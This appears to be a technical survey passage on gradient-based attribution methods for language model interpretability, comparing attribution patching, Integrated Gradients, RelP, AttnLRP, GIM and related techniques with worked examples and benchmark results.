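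### Attribution patching

Researchers often want to know which components of a language model, such as its attention heads or MLP layers, produce a behaviour. They can test this directly with activation patching. For example, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna", and paired each with a second prompt in which the names were swapped. They ran the model on the first prompt, replaced one component's activation with its value from the second, and measured the change in the difference between the two names' logits. This requires a separate run for every component.

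Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient on the first.

Suppose a component's activation is 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and the gradient is 0.5. The estimated effect of swapping in the second value is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is the same method as gradient times input. The baseline is the second prompt, a better choice than zero because it is ordinary text that differs from the first only in the feature under study.

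The estimate is exact if the logit difference changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from 1 to 3. If the effect levels off at 2, the true change is only 0.5. Taking the gradient on the second prompt instead would give an estimate of 0, because the function is flat at 3. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient between the two prompts, which gives the correct change, 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that the single-step version of one Integrated Gradients method takes the gradient on the second prompt, whereas ordinary attribution patching takes it on the first.

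The error can be very large in a real model. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and activation patching over 100 prompt pairs. Their own method, RelP, keeps the formula but modifies the backward pass, and its correlation with activation patching was 0.956. RelP was also more accurate across the seven other models they tested, with the largest gains in the MLP layers and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

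### New changes to the backward pass

RelP, AttnLRP (2024) and GIM (2025) all replace some derivatives with other values. RelP and AttnLRP are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle behind such methods as conservation, which means the contributions in each layer add up to the logit. The contribution is the input times a modified gradient, as in ε-LRP, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes this gradient in a single backward pass.

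The modifications address four parts of a language model where gradient times input goes wrong.

**Normalisation** layers divide a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size, so doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. The products of gradient and input therefore add up to zero, by the same scaling argument that makes them add up to the score in a bias-free ReLU network. For example, the output x1 / √(x1² + x2²) is 0.6 at (3, 4). Its gradient there is (0.128, −0.096), so the products are 0.384 and −0.384. All three methods treat the divisor, 5, as a constant, which changes the gradient to (0.2, 0) and makes the products add up to 0.6.

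Gradient times input can give the wrong sign for smooth activations such as SiLU. At z = −2, SiLU's slope times z is about +0.18, but the unit's output is −0.24. RelP and AttnLRP treat SiLU's sigmoid factor as a constant, which gives the correct −0.24. This is equivalent to the f(z)/z rule of ε-LRP. The ratio can become very large for sigmoid units when z is near 0, but for SiLU it always lies between 0 and 1.

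**Multiplications.** An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which the model computes from its internal values at two positions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces GIM, gives an example in which the query and key both depend on one input. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient times input gives 360, twice the true effect of setting the input to zero. Halving the gradient corrects this.

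Halving gives too low an estimate if a component affects only one of the two factors. If the component supplied the whole query but none of the key, the correct estimate would be the unmodified 180, not the halved 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this and call the correction an oversimplification.

**Attention weights.** A softmax turns the attention scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of values from different positions. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0). Lowering either of the first two scores only shifts weight to the other's position, which holds the same value, so the output stays at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, although lowering both scores far enough would change the output. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair, and found it in every input they examined.

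The three methods differ most in how they handle attention:

| Part of the model | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Constant divisor | Constant divisor | Constant divisor |
| Smooth activation | Constant multiplier | Constant multiplier | Ordinary derivative |
| Gates in MLP layers | Halved gradient | Halved gradient | Halved gradient |
| Attention weights | Constant | Ordinary softmax derivative | Softmax derivative at a higher temperature |
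| Multiplications in attention | No halving | Halved gradient | Halved gradient |

RelP's treatment of attention satisfies conservation but gives no credit to whatever determined the attention weights. GIM uses a higher softmax temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which makes the weights more even. If the weights are (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the values are again (1, 1, 0), this raises the derivative with respect to the first score from 0.010 to 0.021.

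Unlike guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals to show what excites the units, these changes keep evidence against the prediction. They are meant to give each component the right amount of credit, or to predict what a swap would do. But as with guided backpropagation, the result is no longer the derivative of the score. In the multiplication example, raising the input from 3 to 3.01 raises the product by 1.2, which matches the ordinary gradient of 120, not by the 0.6 that the modified gradient implies.

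Edin and colleagues also used the methods to find important input tokens in seven models and six datasets. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, rises when removing the highest-ranked tokens weakens the prediction more. These are the results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
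| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Most of GIM's gain came from the two changes borrowed from earlier work. For the 1B model, comprehensiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the constant divisor and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the higher temperature. Across the 30 combinations in this test, removing the higher temperature lowered comprehensiveness in 17 and raised it in 9. Self-repair seems to be real, but correcting for it with the higher temperature added little here.

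### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a method can find a circuit, the set of components that a model needs for a task. The tasks include completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and there are 12 combinations of task and model. The evaluation keeps the highest-ranked components and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a second prompt. If D is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

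(D with the circuit − D with nothing kept) / (D with everything kept − D with nothing kept).

If D is 4 for the full model, −4 when every component is replaced, and 2 for a circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. The final score is the area under the faithfulness curve for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the components. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because leaving out components that work against the right answer can make D larger than in the full model.

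Arora and colleagues compared the methods in 2026. These are average scores for ranking whole attention heads and MLP layers:

| Method | Backward passes per prompt pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 |
| GIM | 1 | 1.31 |
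| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1 | 2.06 |

Gradient times input performed close to randomly in seven of the 12 combinations. The gradient methods that performed poorly disagreed with the best ranking mainly about MLP layers, which fits the near-zero correlation in GPT-2 Large. AttnLRP and GIM matched Integrated Gradients with about a tenth of the computation. When Arora and colleagues let RelP pass credit through the attention weights in the ordinary way, its score rose only to 0.85, so the halving in attention probably matters too.

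How the methods rank depends on what counts as a component. When Arora and colleagues ranked individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on eight other tasks, gradient times input averaged 1.49 and Integrated Gradients 1.47, but Integrated Gradients was better at finding small circuits that kept the right answer ahead. For connections between components, Edin and colleagues report averages of 0.93 for attribution patching, 1.56 for a version with Integrated Gradients and 2.13 for GIM. When they ignored the signs of the attributions and used the benchmark's other measure, GIM and Integrated Gradients were about equal, so GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

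Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking instead of calculating it from a formula. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the activations of lower-ranked components, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer. Its lead is unsurprising because this training task is very close to what the benchmark measures. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step gives, on average, a weighted form of Integrated Gradients. A version that collected these gradients without updating its ranking scored 1.33, about the same as Integrated Gradients, so the full method's lead over Integrated Gradients comes from learning.

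The benchmark also doesn't measure how well a method predicts the effect of swapping one component. Arora and colleagues included activation patching, which measures that effect exactly. Its score averaged about 1.15 when they swapped activations from the second prompt into the first, and about 0.28, close to random, in the other direction. Components interact, so the ones with the largest individual effects don't necessarily form the best circuit. This may explain why RelP scored no better than random on the names task in GPT-2 Small, although it tracked activation patching closely in GPT-2 Large.

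Combining methods can also help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the effective approaches in a competition on the benchmark included averaging several methods' rankings and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Attributions to learned features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions to such features in GPT-2 Small. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, and computed each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured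 the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

For a probe with one hidden layer and 116 features, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a method based on game theory) agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted the direction of those effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

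The test is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the attributions explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's output. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word, and a perfectly accurate attribution for the probe would then fail the test. A fairer test would compute the gradient of the same logit difference that the intervention changes.

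Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the attributions scored 0.792 at identifying the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.520. This resembles the problem of black pixels in photographs. Deleting a word leaves its features at or near zero, which is close to the average for rarely active features, so multiplying by the difference from that average gives them almost no credit.

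### SmoothGrad on embeddings

SmoothGrad works on embeddings as it does on pixels, by adding noise to every embedding. But a noisy embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token, and embeddings don't have a fixed range of values, as pixels do, to help choose the noise level. The order of the steps also matters, as it does with absolute values for pixels, because opposite gradients cancel only if one averages them before taking the length.

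*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) applied SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. It tested whether the words that help a model predict the next word are the same ones that help predict a reader's brain activity. In the main results, which use Integrated Gradients, the two tasks relied on largely different words. The study shows that SmoothGrad is practical for language models, but not whether the noise made the attributions more accurate.

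Liu and colleagues' token-removal test would be a good way to check this. Researchers could run it on the gradient's length and on gradient times input, both without noise and with several levels of it, and compare the results with those of Integrated Gradients at the same number of backward passes.
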